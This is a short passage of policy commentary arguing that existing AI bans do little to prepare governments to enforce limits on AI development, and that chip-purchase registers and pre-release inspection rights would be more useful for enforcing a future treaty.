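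Most existing AI bans would be poor preparation for enforcing a limit on AI development. Schools can keep phones out of classrooms, and app stores can remove nudification tools, without anyone learning how to find hidden chips or inspect a training run. The agreement on nuclear launch did bring the United States and China together, but it created no inspectors and gave neither country access to the other's systems. A register of large chip purchases, or a right to inspect companies before they release a model, would be less popular than another ban on deepfakes but much more useful to anyone who later had to enforce a treaty.
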